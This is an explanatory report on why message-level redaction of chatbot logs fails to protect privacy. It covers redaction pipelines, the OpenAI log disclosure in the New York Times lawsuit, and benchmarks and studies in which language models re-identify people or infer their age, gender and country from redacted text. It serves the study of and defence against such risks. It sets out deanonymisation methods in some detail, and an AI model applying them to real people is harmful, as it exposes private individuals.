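# Limits of message-level redaction of personal information in conversational data

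## How message-level redaction works and why it is trusted

Redaction means removing or masking personal details in a text before someone else reads it. Hospitals and courts have long done this to patient notes and case files. Companies and researchers now do it to chatbot conversations, because people type a lot about themselves into services like ChatGPT and many outsiders want the logs. These outsiders include academics who study how people use AI, contractors who grade the answers, advertisers, and lawyers.

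The common method is message-level redaction, in which software searches each message separately for details such as names, phone numbers and addresses, and masks what it finds. It keeps no record of earlier messages. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) write that custodians of chat logs treat the remaining text as no longer personal, and therefore safe to share. Critics respond that writing style, topics and combinations of ordinary facts still identify people. They have proposed replacements including redaction that tracks a whole conversation, rewriting the messages, and differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one unit of data can change what a custodian releases.

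### One message through the pipeline

Suppose a chatbot user writes this:

> Hi, I'm Marta Oliveira. I work nights as a pharmacist at Harbour View Hospital in Lowestoft. Can you make this note to my landlord more polite? He can reach me on 07700 900412 or at marta.oliveira@example.com.

A standard pipeline begins with pattern matching, which uses rules to find strings in a particular format. An email address has some characters, an @ sign and a domain with a dot in it, and a British mobile number has eleven digits and starts with 07. Payment card numbers include a check digit calculated from the other digits, which lets the software rule out most random sixteen-digit numbers. These rules need little computing power and work well on details in a standard format. They can't pick out names, because a name like "Marta" has the same format as a word like "Monday".

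The pipeline needs named-entity recognition (NER) to find names. NER software marks spans of text as people, places, organisations and similar types. Developers train an NER model on sentences in which annotators have marked the names, and the model then predicts a label for each word in new text from the word itself and its neighbours. Here it should label "Marta Oliveira" a person, "Harbour View Hospital" an organisation and "Lowestoft" a location.

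The last step is replacement. The operator can delete the marked spans, black them out or swap in invented values, but a common choice is a placeholder that keeps the type:

> Hi, I'm PERSON. I work nights as a pharmacist at ORGANISATION in LOCATION. Can you make this note to my landlord more polite? He can reach me on PHONE or at EMAIL.

This looks like a good result. A researcher can still see that a shift worker wanted help with a note to a landlord, and every detail that directly identifies Marta is gone.

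Microsoft's Presidio is the most widely adopted open-source tool of this kind and can detect more than twenty types of personal detail, according to *CAMP* (Panjwani, 2026). It combines patterns with NER and gives each match a confidence score. A nearby word such as "phone" can raise a doubtful number's score above the operator's threshold. Presidio carries nothing over from one message to the next.

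Suppose Marta comes back the next day and asks how to explain to her twins, who start school this year, why she sleeps in the daytime. A week later she asks for jokes for a speech she is giving on behalf of the cornet players, because her brass band came second in the regional final. Neither message contains a name, number or place, so the software leaves both unchanged, and each is harmless enough on its own.

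Together, the three messages describe a hospital pharmacist who works night shifts, has twins aged about four or five, and plays the cornet in a band that came second in a regional contest. Contest results are public, and bands post photographs of their members. Someone could probably identify Marta in an evening without any of the masked words.

This only works if the reader can tell that the three messages come from one person. That is obvious within a single conversation, and across conversations it takes only a user label or something that serves as one. Panjwani points out that assistants that call an outside model send it the whole conversation so far with every new message, so the messages are linked by design. Panjwani's example is a bank customer who gives a name, a city, an employer and an income at different points in one chat. Any NER model worth using would catch the name and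 the city, so the paper goes too far in claiming that no single message there would trigger a per-message tool. The income is a better example of what such a tool could miss, because Panjwani had to add a custom rule to Presidio to detect salaries.

### Where people rely on it

Research releases are the easiest use to document. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's models, from people who agreed to share them in return for free access. Its curators ran Presidio over the text once, according to *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), which still detected some kind of personal detail in over 70% of the queries it sampled. Each WildChat conversation also comes with the user's country and a hashed IP address, a scrambled code that hides the address but is always the same for that address, so a reader can group the conversations that came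 from it. LMSYS-Chat-1M is another million conversations, gathered by the team behind the Chatbot Arena comparison site, with names replaced by placeholders such as NAME_1. The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts include 125 interviews in which an AI asked scientists how they use AI in their research. Anthropic published them with partial redactions, and *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) later used them as a target for deanonymization.

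Firms also use masking tools to remove names from staff or customer messages before they reach a model that another company runs. Redaction seems a natural precaution in human review too, because a contractor who grades an answer about a landlord does not need the tenant's phone number, but it is harder to say how much redaction happens there. In *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, Ferreira (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had hired hundreds of contractors to read logs, some of which contained personal information. Two users have since brought a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their chats were (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

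The most closely watched use is in court. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in New York for copying their articles, and they want chat logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduces those articles for users. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The publishers, who file jointly as the News Plaintiffs (2026), accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million logs as a first step. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the sample was chosen at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024.

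OpenAI then resisted handing over the full sample, offering instead to search the logs itself and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this offer and in November 2025 ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* recounts. She refused to reconsider in December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) explains that the judges considered the logs relevant and the request proportionate, and thought that anonymisation and a protective order (a court order that restricts what the receiving side may do with the material) reduced the privacy concerns. Many people who had no part in the lawsuit therefore had their conversations given to the other side's lawyers, partly because the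 logs were redacted.

OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* confirms that the company complied under protest and describes a process "intended to remove or mask" private information, along with access controls. In their July 2026 motion for sanctions, the publishers say that OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions applied by an AI tool. At a hearing a month later, Judge Wang calculated that this came to over a thousand redactions per log and called the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, but the News Plaintiffs complain that it still masks some of their own names and web domains, which they need to search for. This account comes from one party, though the judge's remarks are taken from the hearing transcript.

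In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). At the start of November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

### What privacy law requires

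Judge Wang decided the matter under the ordinary rules for exchanging evidence. Privacy law has more definite standards. Zaman and Garimella name two quite different ones that people cite when they redact text: Safe Harbor under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and Recital 26 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation.

Under Safe Harbor, a hospital or insurer may treat a record as de-identified once it has removed eighteen kinds of identifier, including names, email addresses, account numbers, dates more exact than a year and most places smaller than a state. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from what remains. The rule applies to health providers, insurers and their contractors, so it doesn't cover most chatbot logs. But redaction software works similarly, finding and removing the types of information on a list.

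Recital 26 of the GDPR sets a test instead of listing identifiers. Data counts as anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by any means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, time and technology available. A dataset can therefore stop being anonymous without being changed, because searching and matching have become easier.

In a 2014 opinion the European data protection regulators, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, turned this into three questions about a dataset:

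- Singling out: can someone isolate the records of one individual?
- Linkability: can someone connect two records that concern the same person?
- Inference: can someone deduce a further fact about a person with significant probability?

Marta's redacted messages do badly on all of them. Her job, twins and cornet together single her out, a shared user code would link the messages, and a reader could make a fair guess at her age.

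### Older cases of re-identification

A direct identifier, such as a full name or a passport number, points to one person by itself. A quasi-identifier is a detail that many people share, such as an employer or a town, but that can single someone out when combined with other details. Around 2000, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calculated that postcode, birth date and gender together were unique for 87% of the US population, a result that Lermen and colleagues take as the starting point of the field. Philippe Golle later recalculated the figure as 63%, still a majority.

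Sweeney's work led to k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if each combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k records. With k set to 5, someone who knows your postcode, birth year and gender can narrow the search to five rows at best. The data holder achieves this by making entries less specific, for instance by giving a district instead of a full postcode, or by removing rows that stand out. The method requires columns and a decision in advance about which ones are quasi-identifiers. Chat logs have no columns, and they can include details, such as playing the cornet, that nobody would think to put on a list of risky fields.

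The AOL case is closer to chat. In August 2006 the company published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each account name. Within days two New York Times reporters worked out that user 4417749 was Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for local services and for other people called Arnold, and the number linked these searches. AOL had left the text of the searches unchanged, so the case doesn't quite prove that redaction fails, though people often cite it as proof. A modern tool would probably have masked both "Arnold" and "Lilburn".

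Netflix released film ratings from about half a million subscribers, without names, for a programming contest. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a handful of ratings could be enough to match a subscriber to a public profile on the film site IMDb. The records held only films, scores and dates, and no list of personal details would have included a person's taste in films.

Prose, however, lacks the tabular structure of ratings. Lermen and colleagues argue that this is why people writing under pseudonyms mostly went unidentified for so long, since matching them required either structured data or hours of work by a skilled investigator. They think language models have now removed most of that work.

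### Three different failures

Much of the argument about redaction goes wrong because people use one word, usually "leak", for three different things.

- **A missed identifier.** Marta types her address as "marta dot oliveira at example dot com", or writes her name without capitals, and the tool passes over it.
- **Re-identification.** The tool masks everything on its list, and a reader still works out that the writer is Marta Oliveira.
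- **Attribute inference.** The reader never learns who the writer is, but estimates something she did not state, such as her age or the country she grew up in.

A better detector can fix missed identifiers but may not help with re-identification or attribute inference. Re-identification depends on what other information is available, in this case the band's web page, so the same log can be safe one year and unsafe the next. Attribute inference needs no outside record of the person, and it can do harm even when it is wrong, since an advertiser or an insurer may still act on the guess.

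Masking names, guessing users' traits and identifying users each need separate evidence. A tool's success in masking 99% of names is weak evidence about whether a model can guess the users' ages. Even if a model can guess most users' countries, people may still be unable to name any of those users.

### Precision, recall and weighted F1

Studies of all three failures report their results in the same few measures. If a model guesses chat users' gender from redacted text, its precision for women is the share of its guesses of "woman" that are right. Recall is the share of the women that it correctly identifies. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

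| Group | Users in group | Guesses | Correct guesses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 7 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Women | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Weighted F1 averages the groups' F1 scores by group size, which here gives 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.68. That score looks respectable, but the model found only one woman in three, and answering "man" every time would score 0.58. A weighted F1 means little without the score for always guessing the largest group and the recall for the smaller groups.

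For a redaction tool, recall is the share of identifying spans that it masks, and precision is the share of its masks that cover something identifying. An operator can nearly always raise recall by telling the tool to mask anything doubtful, but this lowers precision. OpenAI seems to have done this in its 19 billion redactions, leaving data that the judge called "unusable". In re-identification, the attacker can also decline to guess. An attacker who names ten people out of a hundred and gets nine right has a precision of 90% and a recall of only 9%, but those nine people have still been identified.

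### The case for redaction

The trust in message-level redaction is not foolish. The software runs on the operator's own machines and costs little, anyone can inspect what it removed, and most of the text survives in a form that researchers can use. The reasoning behind it, though people seldom write it out, goes roughly like this:

1. The tools find the identifying spans.
2. What reveals a person lies in such spans.
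3. Each message can be judged alone.
4. Therefore the remainder is safe to share.

The claim about the tools is an engineering claim. It is clearly true for email addresses in standard form and less clearly true for nicknames or typing errors. If it is false today, a better model may make it true next year.

The most important claim is that identity sits in particular spans, because if that is wrong, better detection cannot fix it. The claim is plausible for a single message, since a stranger who reads one redacted message about a landlord learns almost nothing about who wrote it. The re-identification of some Netflix users from their ratings is evidence against it. If a person's style or the mix of subjects they bring up is itself revealing, there is no particular span to mask.

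Redaction tools judge each message alone partly because a tool without memory is simpler to build and to run on billions of messages. This approach is also reasonable when nobody can link a message to others from the same person, as with a one-off question. But the operators hold long chat histories, where each person's messages are linked.

The conclusion also varies in strength. The court in New York accepted redaction together with a protective order, under which the publishers' lawyers would answer to a judge for any misuse. Anyone could download WildChat, and redaction was the main protection for the people in it.

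## What redaction tools miss and how their success is measured

The case for message-level redaction starts with the claim that the tools find the identifying spans. Developers usually test this by having people label every name, number and place in a set of texts and then reporting the tool's recall. Some researchers now give the redacted text to a language model instead and count what it can still infer about the people in the text. The same redacted text can score very well on one measure and badly on the other.

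### Two scores for one message

Suppose Marta asks a chatbot to tidy up this complaint:

> I'm Marta Oliveira, staff number 558213, at Harbour View Hospital in Lowestoft. On 3 May my manager, Paul Reeve, moved me to days. Anita Shah, Tom Birch and Joan Peck have ignored me since 9 May. Write to marta.oliveira@example.com or ring 07700 900412. I'd been the only night pharmacist here since my twins were born.

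An annotator would probably label twelve spans: five people, two dates, the staff number, the hospital, the town, the email address and the phone number. If the tool masks all but "Lowestoft", its recall is eleven out of twelve, or 92%. But a reader can still tell that the writer was the only night pharmacist at a hospital in Lowestoft, and anyone who works there could name her.

Recall gives every labelled span equal weight and doesn't cover unlabelled text. If the tool had missed "9 May" instead, its recall would be the same, but the mistake would hardly matter. A tool that masked all twelve spans would score 100% and still leave in the night shifts and the twins, because annotators don't usually label such details.

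A longer list of labels would help only up to a point. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022), Brown, Lee and colleagues argue that nobody can write a specification for finding private information in free text, because whether something is private depends on context. They say that removing specified details reduces the risk to "some (unknown) extent". The newer benchmarks are attempts to measure that extent.

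### From leftover facts to a risk of identification

An exact date of birth narrows the search for a person far more than their gender does. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, therefore weight leftover facts by how far they narrow down the US population. They start from individual records, without names, that the US Census Bureau publishes from its American Community Survey. From these they take nine quasi-identifiers: state, gender, date of birth, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship. They then build and attack each text as follows:

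1. They choose five of the nine at random and draw a person whom those five facts would correctly identify with a probability above 90%.
2. They invent direct identifiers to match, such as a name typical for the person's age and gender, and add one of them to the profile.
3. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, writes a medical appointment, a chatbot conversation or a meeting that conveys the chosen details.
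4. A redaction tool processes the text.
5. GPT-4.1, now acting as the attacker, guesses each detail from what is left.

If the attacker gets a direct identifier right, the risk is 1. Otherwise, Krčo and colleagues apply a statistical model that Luc Rocher and colleagues published in 2019, using only the quasi-identifiers the attacker guessed correctly. The model estimates the chance that somebody in the US who matches those facts is the right person. If about four people match, the chance is roughly one in four. Krčo and colleagues count a person as re-identified when the risk is above 0.2, which corresponds to the common k-anonymity threshold of k = 5.

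The texts come in three levels of difficulty. Easy texts state the details in standard form, and hard ones use slang, odd formatting or partial masking. Implicit texts only hint at the details and contain no direct identifiers, since there is no realistic way to hint at a phone number. The main experiments use 100 profiles. The table gives the share of texts whose subject the attacker re-identified.

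| Tool | Type | Easy | Hard | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No redaction | – | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure | NER | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | NER | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Scrubadub | NER | 37% | 89% | 29% |
| Textwash | NER | 39% | 55% | 32% |
| UniNER | NER | 41% | 81% | 37% |
| GliNER | NER | 67% | 71% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1, Anthropic prompt | Language model | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic prompt | Language model | 48% | 64% | 33% |
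| Llama 3.1 8B, Anthropic prompt | Language model | 37% | 72% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1, Rescriber prompt | Language model | 45% | 76% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Rescriber prompt | Language model | 36% | 63% | 25% |

The Anthropic prompt is a general instruction to mask identifying information, while the Rescriber prompt lists the details to look for. A twelfth tool, TEM, randomly replaces words with similar ones, and the attacker still succeeded on 88% of the easy and hard texts.

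On easy texts, the tools masked most direct identifiers, and the remaining risk came mainly from quasi-identifiers. On hard texts, NER tools such as Presidio and Scrubadub began to miss direct identifiers as well. Krčo and colleagues describe language models as more robust on hard texts. That seems true for direct identifiers, but the overall risk is nearly the same, averaging 67% for the five language-model set-ups and 68% for the six NER tools. Azure's risk figures were low, but it often removed words that identified nobody. GPT-4.1 with the Anthropic prompt left more of the text intact but required more computation.

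The implicit texts are weaker evidence because the attacker re-identified only 32% of their subjects even without redaction, which left the tools little risk to reduce. Most of that risk remained after redaction. Two tools did slightly worse than no redaction, probably by chance, given the small sample.

Language made a large difference to Presidio's performance but little to Azure's or GPT-4.1's. On 50 easy texts in each language, the attacker's success rate against Presidio was 48% in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Simplified Chinese. The rate was 14% to 16% against Azure and 24% to 26% against GPT-4.1. Krčo and colleagues attribute Presidio's result to the weaker NER models available for other languages.

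Longer texts give a tool more chances to fail. With nine easy quasi-identifiers in a text and no direct identifier, the attacker succeeded against Presidio 60% of the time. This matters for chat logs because one user may mention dozens of such facts over a few months.

The researchers also tried attacker-guided rewriting, in which a model guesses the person's details and then rewrites the text that revealed them. When they told the model exactly which details to protect, re-identification on easy texts fell to 2%. When they gave it Presidio's standard list of details instead, the rate was 56%, higher than with Presidio itself. A custodian of real chats won't know in advance which details will matter, so the 56% figure is probably more realistic.

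These percentages are not estimates for ordinary chat users, because Krčo and colleagues deliberately chose people whom a few facts single out and put those facts into every text. Their attacker also never looks anyone up. The risk score assumes that somebody could check the guesses against a register of the whole population, whereas other researchers have had web-search agents try to name the people behind masked transcripts. On the other hand, GPT-4.1 is now an old model. Krčo and colleagues tried newer models as attackers, but some, such as GPT-5, often refused to guess.

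### Everyone else in the text

RAT-Bench scores only one person per text, but Marta's complaint also names four colleagues, who did not choose to share anything with a chatbot. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPIA, a benchmark that covers everyone in a text. It contains 675 documents: 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 531 synthetic online posts. Annotators listed all 1,712 people in these documents and the 7,040 facts that a reader could infer about them, in fifteen categories ranging from passport number to occupation.

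To score a tool, an attacker model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) reads the redacted document, lists the people in it and guesses facts about each. A correct guess scores 1 and a partly correct one, such as "California" for Los Angeles, scores 0.5. The protection rate is then

protection = 1 − (facts the attacker still infers ÷ facts a reader could infer from the original),

with both counts taken over everyone in the document. Say Marta's complaint supports eight facts about her and two about Paul Reeve, and the attacker recovers four of hers and both of his. Protection is 1 − 6/10, or 40%. SPIA also reports the average of the individual rates, which here is 25%, because Marta keeps half her facts private and Reeve keeps none.

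Oh and colleagues ran their comparison on 295 hand-annotated documents. In the court judgments, an NER model called Longformer masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers and 92.3% of the quasi-identifiers, where an identifier counted only if the model masked every mention of it. The protection rate was 33%, meaning the attacker could still infer two-thirds of the facts. On the online posts, the same model masked fewer direct identifiers (87%) but protected more facts (60%). The posts average 260 characters, compared with nearly 4,000 for the judgments, so they give an attacker much less context.

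A method that asks GPT-4.1 to find and redact listed categories masked all of the direct identifiers in the judgments and 99% of the quasi-identifiers. Its score on masking, the usual measure, was only slightly higher than Longformer's, but it protected 67% of the facts, twice as many as Longformer. Across all nineteen combinations of method and model, the masking score was 10 to 61 percentage points higher than the protection score. A high masking score is therefore a poor guide to which tool protects people better.

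SPIA measures whether personal attributes can be inferred, so a protection rate of 33% does not mean that a reader could identify two-thirds of the people. Every fact counts the same, so guessing that a judge is a man lowers the rate as much as recovering a passport number, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge. SPIA also uses documents about people. Evidence on what models can guess about chat users comes from separate work on chat histories that ChatGPT users donated.

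The benchmark shows that protecting the main person can leave other people in the document exposed. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the judgments to protect the person who brought the case, it protected 47% of the facts about that person but only 36% of the facts about everyone in the document. The same problem arises in chat logs whenever users ask for advice about a partner, a boss or a child.

### An attacker who already knows three things

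Someone reading a redacted dataset often already knows something about a person in it. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who knows three facts about someone in the data, perhaps from social media or personal acquaintance, and wants to find that person's record and learn the rest. They tested this attack on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions that each describe a patient, and on WildChat.

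First, a language model breaks each record into short single claims, such as "the patient recently lost his job". The researchers pick three claims at random from the original record and reword them, since a real attacker would rarely have the exact text. A search model then finds the redacted record closest to each claim, and the record with the most matches is selected. Finally, another model compares the original claims with the selected record and scores how much of the information remains.

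With no redaction, the search found the right medical record 92% of the time and the right WildChat conversation 97% of the time. After Microsoft's commercial Azure tool removed personal details, those rates fell to 79% and 82%. Xin and colleagues report in their summary that the attacker could still recover 74% of the information in both datasets. With no redaction the figure was 85%, so the tool reduced the leak by eleven percentage points.

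Some of the 74% doesn't come from the redacted data, because the three starting facts already reveal part of the rest. Xin and colleagues put this part at 20% for the medical records and 35% for WildChat. Success also depended on which facts the attacker knew. Against Azure, the search succeeded 62% of the time when the attacker knew the first three claims in a medical record, which tend to cover age, sex and the main complaint. It succeeded 82% of the time with the last three, which are often lab results and other unusual details. Azure had masked some of the standard facts and left the unusual ones.

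Redaction also changed little because Azure had few names and numbers left to find in either dataset. Exam questions rarely name their patients, who are invented, and WildChat's curators had already run Presidio over the conversations before publishing them. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether text with few direct identifiers is safe to share, though not of how well Azure detects them. Such text is mostly unsafe against an attacker who knows three facts about a person and knows that the person is in the data. An ex-partner or a colleague could plausibly know this much, though a stranger probably wouldn't.

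### Missed names and the filter at OpenAI

OpenAI runs a redaction model between real chats and human readers, and has published a good deal about what that model can miss. In April 2026 it released Privacy Filter, which anyone can download and which is small enough to run on a laptop. OpenAI also uses a fine-tuned version in its own privacy work. According to the model card by OpenAI (2026), the filter labels eight types of span:

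- names of private individuals, including usernames
- addresses
- email addresses
- phone numbers
- private web or IP addresses
- dates that identify someone, such as a date of birth
- account numbers
- secrets, such as passwords

The filter has no label for occupations, illnesses, family or hobbies. OpenAI deliberately trained it to focus on personal identifiers and often to keep context that isn't strongly linked to a person, so it would not redact mentions of Marta's twins or her cornet.

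On a standard benchmark of synthetic text, the filter's recall is 98% and its precision is 94%. Recall is lower in OpenAI's own stress tests. It is 86% across all eight types when the text introduces the detail, as in "this is my home landline number". Without such a clue, it falls to 58% overall, and from 92% to 32% for phone numbers. Addresses are the worst type, with 41% recall even with the clue. Recall is 67% when people write digits as words and 63% when they put odd spaces in a detail.

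The filter catches names more reliably in these tests, at 99% with a clue and 89% without. But OpenAI warns that it can miss uncommon names, initials and names that follow regional conventions, and that it is more likely to miss names underrepresented in the training data. If so, the filter protects some groups of people less than others. Recall also varied by language in one test, where with the clue it was 96% in English and between about 72% and 82% in eleven other languages. When OpenAI spelled out details in the phonetic alphabet, precision fell to 27%, partly because the filter mistook words like "Charlie" and "Oscar" for names.

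OpenAI states that its filter is not an anonymisation tool, and it recommends human review for medical, legal and financial text.

Contractors who grade ChatGPT's answers are among the people who read what the filter misses. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents and real prompts that these reviewers may see whole conversations, without usernames. OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information first but that sensitive details can still get through. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) adds that this happens especially in shorter sessions, which would fit the filter's dependence on clues in the conversation. Nobody has published how often sensitive details get through.

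Reviewers reportedly also see a summary of the user's "memories", the notes ChatGPT keeps about a person from earlier chats. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, writes that the summary appears above the prompt and sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live. Tech Times UK also mentions hobbies and background. Both outlets rely on Cox's reporting, so they don't confirm it independently.

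If the reports are right, this summary could matter more than the occasional missed phone number. A contractor who opened Marta's note to her landlord might read above it that she is a hospital pharmacist, has young twins and plays in a brass band. Together, those facts would identify her even if the filter worked perfectly on the message.

OpenAI says on its help pages that outside providers work under confidentiality obligations, and that users can opt out of having their content used to improve its models. Constantin points out that redaction doesn't settle the legal question in Europe. The EU's top court ruled in 2025 that a company's duty to tell people who will receive their data applies even if the recipient can't identify them.

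### What redaction does well

Redaction is still worth doing because anyone with access to a log can call a phone number or try a password they find in it. Exact strings like these are also easy to search for across millions of records, and a language model trained on the logs may memorise them and output them to a stranger.

In the benchmarks, good tools remove most such strings when people write them in the usual way. In RAT-Bench, GPT-4.1 with the Anthropic prompt missed 1% of direct identifiers in texts that each contained only one, written in standard form. Even on texts full of quasi-identifiers, the tools in the table reduced the attacker's success from 100% to between 22% and 67%. That is a large reduction in risk, and it makes the tools worth using even though some risk remains.

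None of the three benchmarks tests whether redaction reduces memorisation, since none involves training a model on redacted text. Redaction should help, because a model can't memorise a phone number that was never in its training data, but the model could still memorise the story around the number.

Krčo and colleagues found that NER tools need much less computation than language models. The evidence on whether redacted text stays useful is more mixed. In the tests by Xin and colleagues, a language model answered 69% of the medical questions correctly with the original patient descriptions, 67% after Azure's redaction and 44% with no description at all. Azure's redaction did not distort the mix of topics in WildChat either, although the text became somewhat less coherent. In RAT-Bench, by contrast, the same company's tool removed a lot of harmless material. This is probably because Krčo and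 colleagues filled their texts with personal details, while the other two datasets had few left to remove. Redaction does the least damage to text that had few identifiers to begin with, but it also adds the least protection there.

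## Inferring age, gender and country from redacted chat histories

Most messages to a chatbot contain no name or number for a redaction tool to find. People ask for help with code, recipes, job applications and family arguments. Zaman and Garimella tested whether a language model could guess the age, gender and country of the people who write such messages. Their study used complete ChatGPT histories from real users, whereas RAT-Bench uses invented people. The users also filled in a survey, so the researchers could check each guess.

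The first version of the paper reported weighted F1 scores of 0.88 for country, 0.90 for gender and 0.84 for age. The revised version reports 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. The model still guesses country well and gender moderately well, but it is much worse at guessing age than the first version reported.

### Where the method comes from

Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich introduced this kind of attack in *Beyond Memorization* (2023). Earlier researchers usually had to train a classifier on many labelled examples to guess authors' age and gender from text. Staab and colleagues instead gave GPT-4 and other models the comments of real Reddit users and asked for guesses. In one of their examples, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a phrase a redaction tool would not be expected to mask, even though the traffic manoeuvre is associated with Melbourne.

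GPT-4 could infer location, income and gender, among other things, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 can infer your income, location or gender from chats*. Staab and colleagues reported that a model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and that one of its top three guesses was right up to 95% of the time.

Chat histories are private and often cover more of a person's life than Reddit comments, which are public and written for an audience. But chat histories are harder to study because a researcher needs both the history and its author's actual age, gender and country.

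### A thousand donated histories

Zaman and Garimella recruited ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each donor exported their whole chat history and gave their age, gender and country. The donations, from February 2026, contained 1,242,109 user messages. The researchers discarded ChatGPT's replies and dropped anyone with ten messages or fewer. Their main analysis covers 1,057 people, of whom 456 lived in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan. Two-thirds were men, and only 59 people were 45 or older.

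The study began with an audit of what donors had disclosed. Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, checked the messages for twenty categories of personal information and assigned 34.5% of the messages to a category. Of these, 25% concerned work and education, 19% habits, and 12% mood and personality. Only 1.5% explicitly mentioned age, and 0.3% gender. The median donor first disclosed personal information within the first 14% of their history, and donors on average did not become more guarded with experience.

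The 34.5% figure depends on a very broad definition of disclosure. The prompt told the model to treat every question as an implicit disclosure about the user, so a question about repaying a loan could count as information about wealth. The low figures for age and gender are more useful. They suggest that people seldom describe themselves directly, so a filter for statements like "I'm a woman" would find very little to remove.

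The researchers used such a filter to prepare the inference test. Llama read each message separately and flagged explicit statements such as "I am 25", "as a mother" or "I am Christian". They say that in the first version they kept only users with no flagged messages.

This is hard to believe. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) describes what is evidently the same group, with the same numbers by country, gender and age, and mentions only the minimum message count as a reason for leaving donors out. It counts 1,086,489 messages from these 1,057 people, which leaves about 156,000 from everyone else. The audit flagged 428,865 messages, so at least 273,000 of those must have come from the main group. The audit's definition was broader than the filter's, so the two claims don't strictly contradict each other. Still, the median user in this group wrote 427 messages, and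 it isn't credible that a thousand such people never gave their age or mentioned being a parent.

### The attack and its scores

The attacker was Llama-3.3-70B again. For each user, the researchers asked it to write two or three sentences of reasoning and then choose one of four age brackets for age, male or female for gender, or any country for country. They gave it the earliest 5% of the user's messages, then 10%, and so on up to the full history. With three attributes and twenty steps, this required up to 63,000 prompts.

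Llama had never trained on these conversations. It relied on general knowledge about what different kinds of people write, so opting out of having chats used for training does not protect a user from this attack.

Zaman and Garimella deliberately used the same model as both filter and attacker. They argue that the attacker then has no information the filter lacked, because the same model has already classified every message as harmless. But the filter checked one message at a time for explicit statements of personal information, whereas the attacker could combine clues from months of messages. A question about changing 50,000 naira into dollars would pass the filter but still suggest that the user lives in Nigeria.

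The table compares the weighted F1 scores with those for always guessing the largest group.

| Attribute | Possible answers | Always guessing the largest group | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Any country | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 2 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Age | 4 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.51 |

The revised version also compares Llama with XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. XGBoost scored only 0.52 on country but came close to Llama on age, so a much simpler program can apparently find most of the clues to age in these histories. Llama, however, needs no labelled examples, so an attacker can use it without first learning the ages of some of the users.

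These scores come from one model released in 2024. Newer models may well infer more, although some may refuse, as GPT-5 often did when Krčo and colleagues tried it as an attacker. The donors were mostly young and comfortable with technology, so the results could differ for other users.

### Why the first version's scores were too high

In the first version, the researchers stopped at the first guess that matched the survey answer and scored that one. They used the guess from the full history only if the model had been wrong at all twenty steps. This gave the model up to twenty chances to be right, but a real attacker wouldn't know the answer and so couldn't tell which guess to keep.

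Suppose a program picks one of the four age brackets at random at each step, without reading anything. Its chance of being wrong on one try is 3/4, and its chance of being wrong on twenty independent tries is

(3/4)²⁰ ≈ 0.003.

The program would therefore guess correctly at least once for 99.7% of users, and the stopping rule would give it a nearly perfect score. With one guess per user, it would be right 25% of the time.

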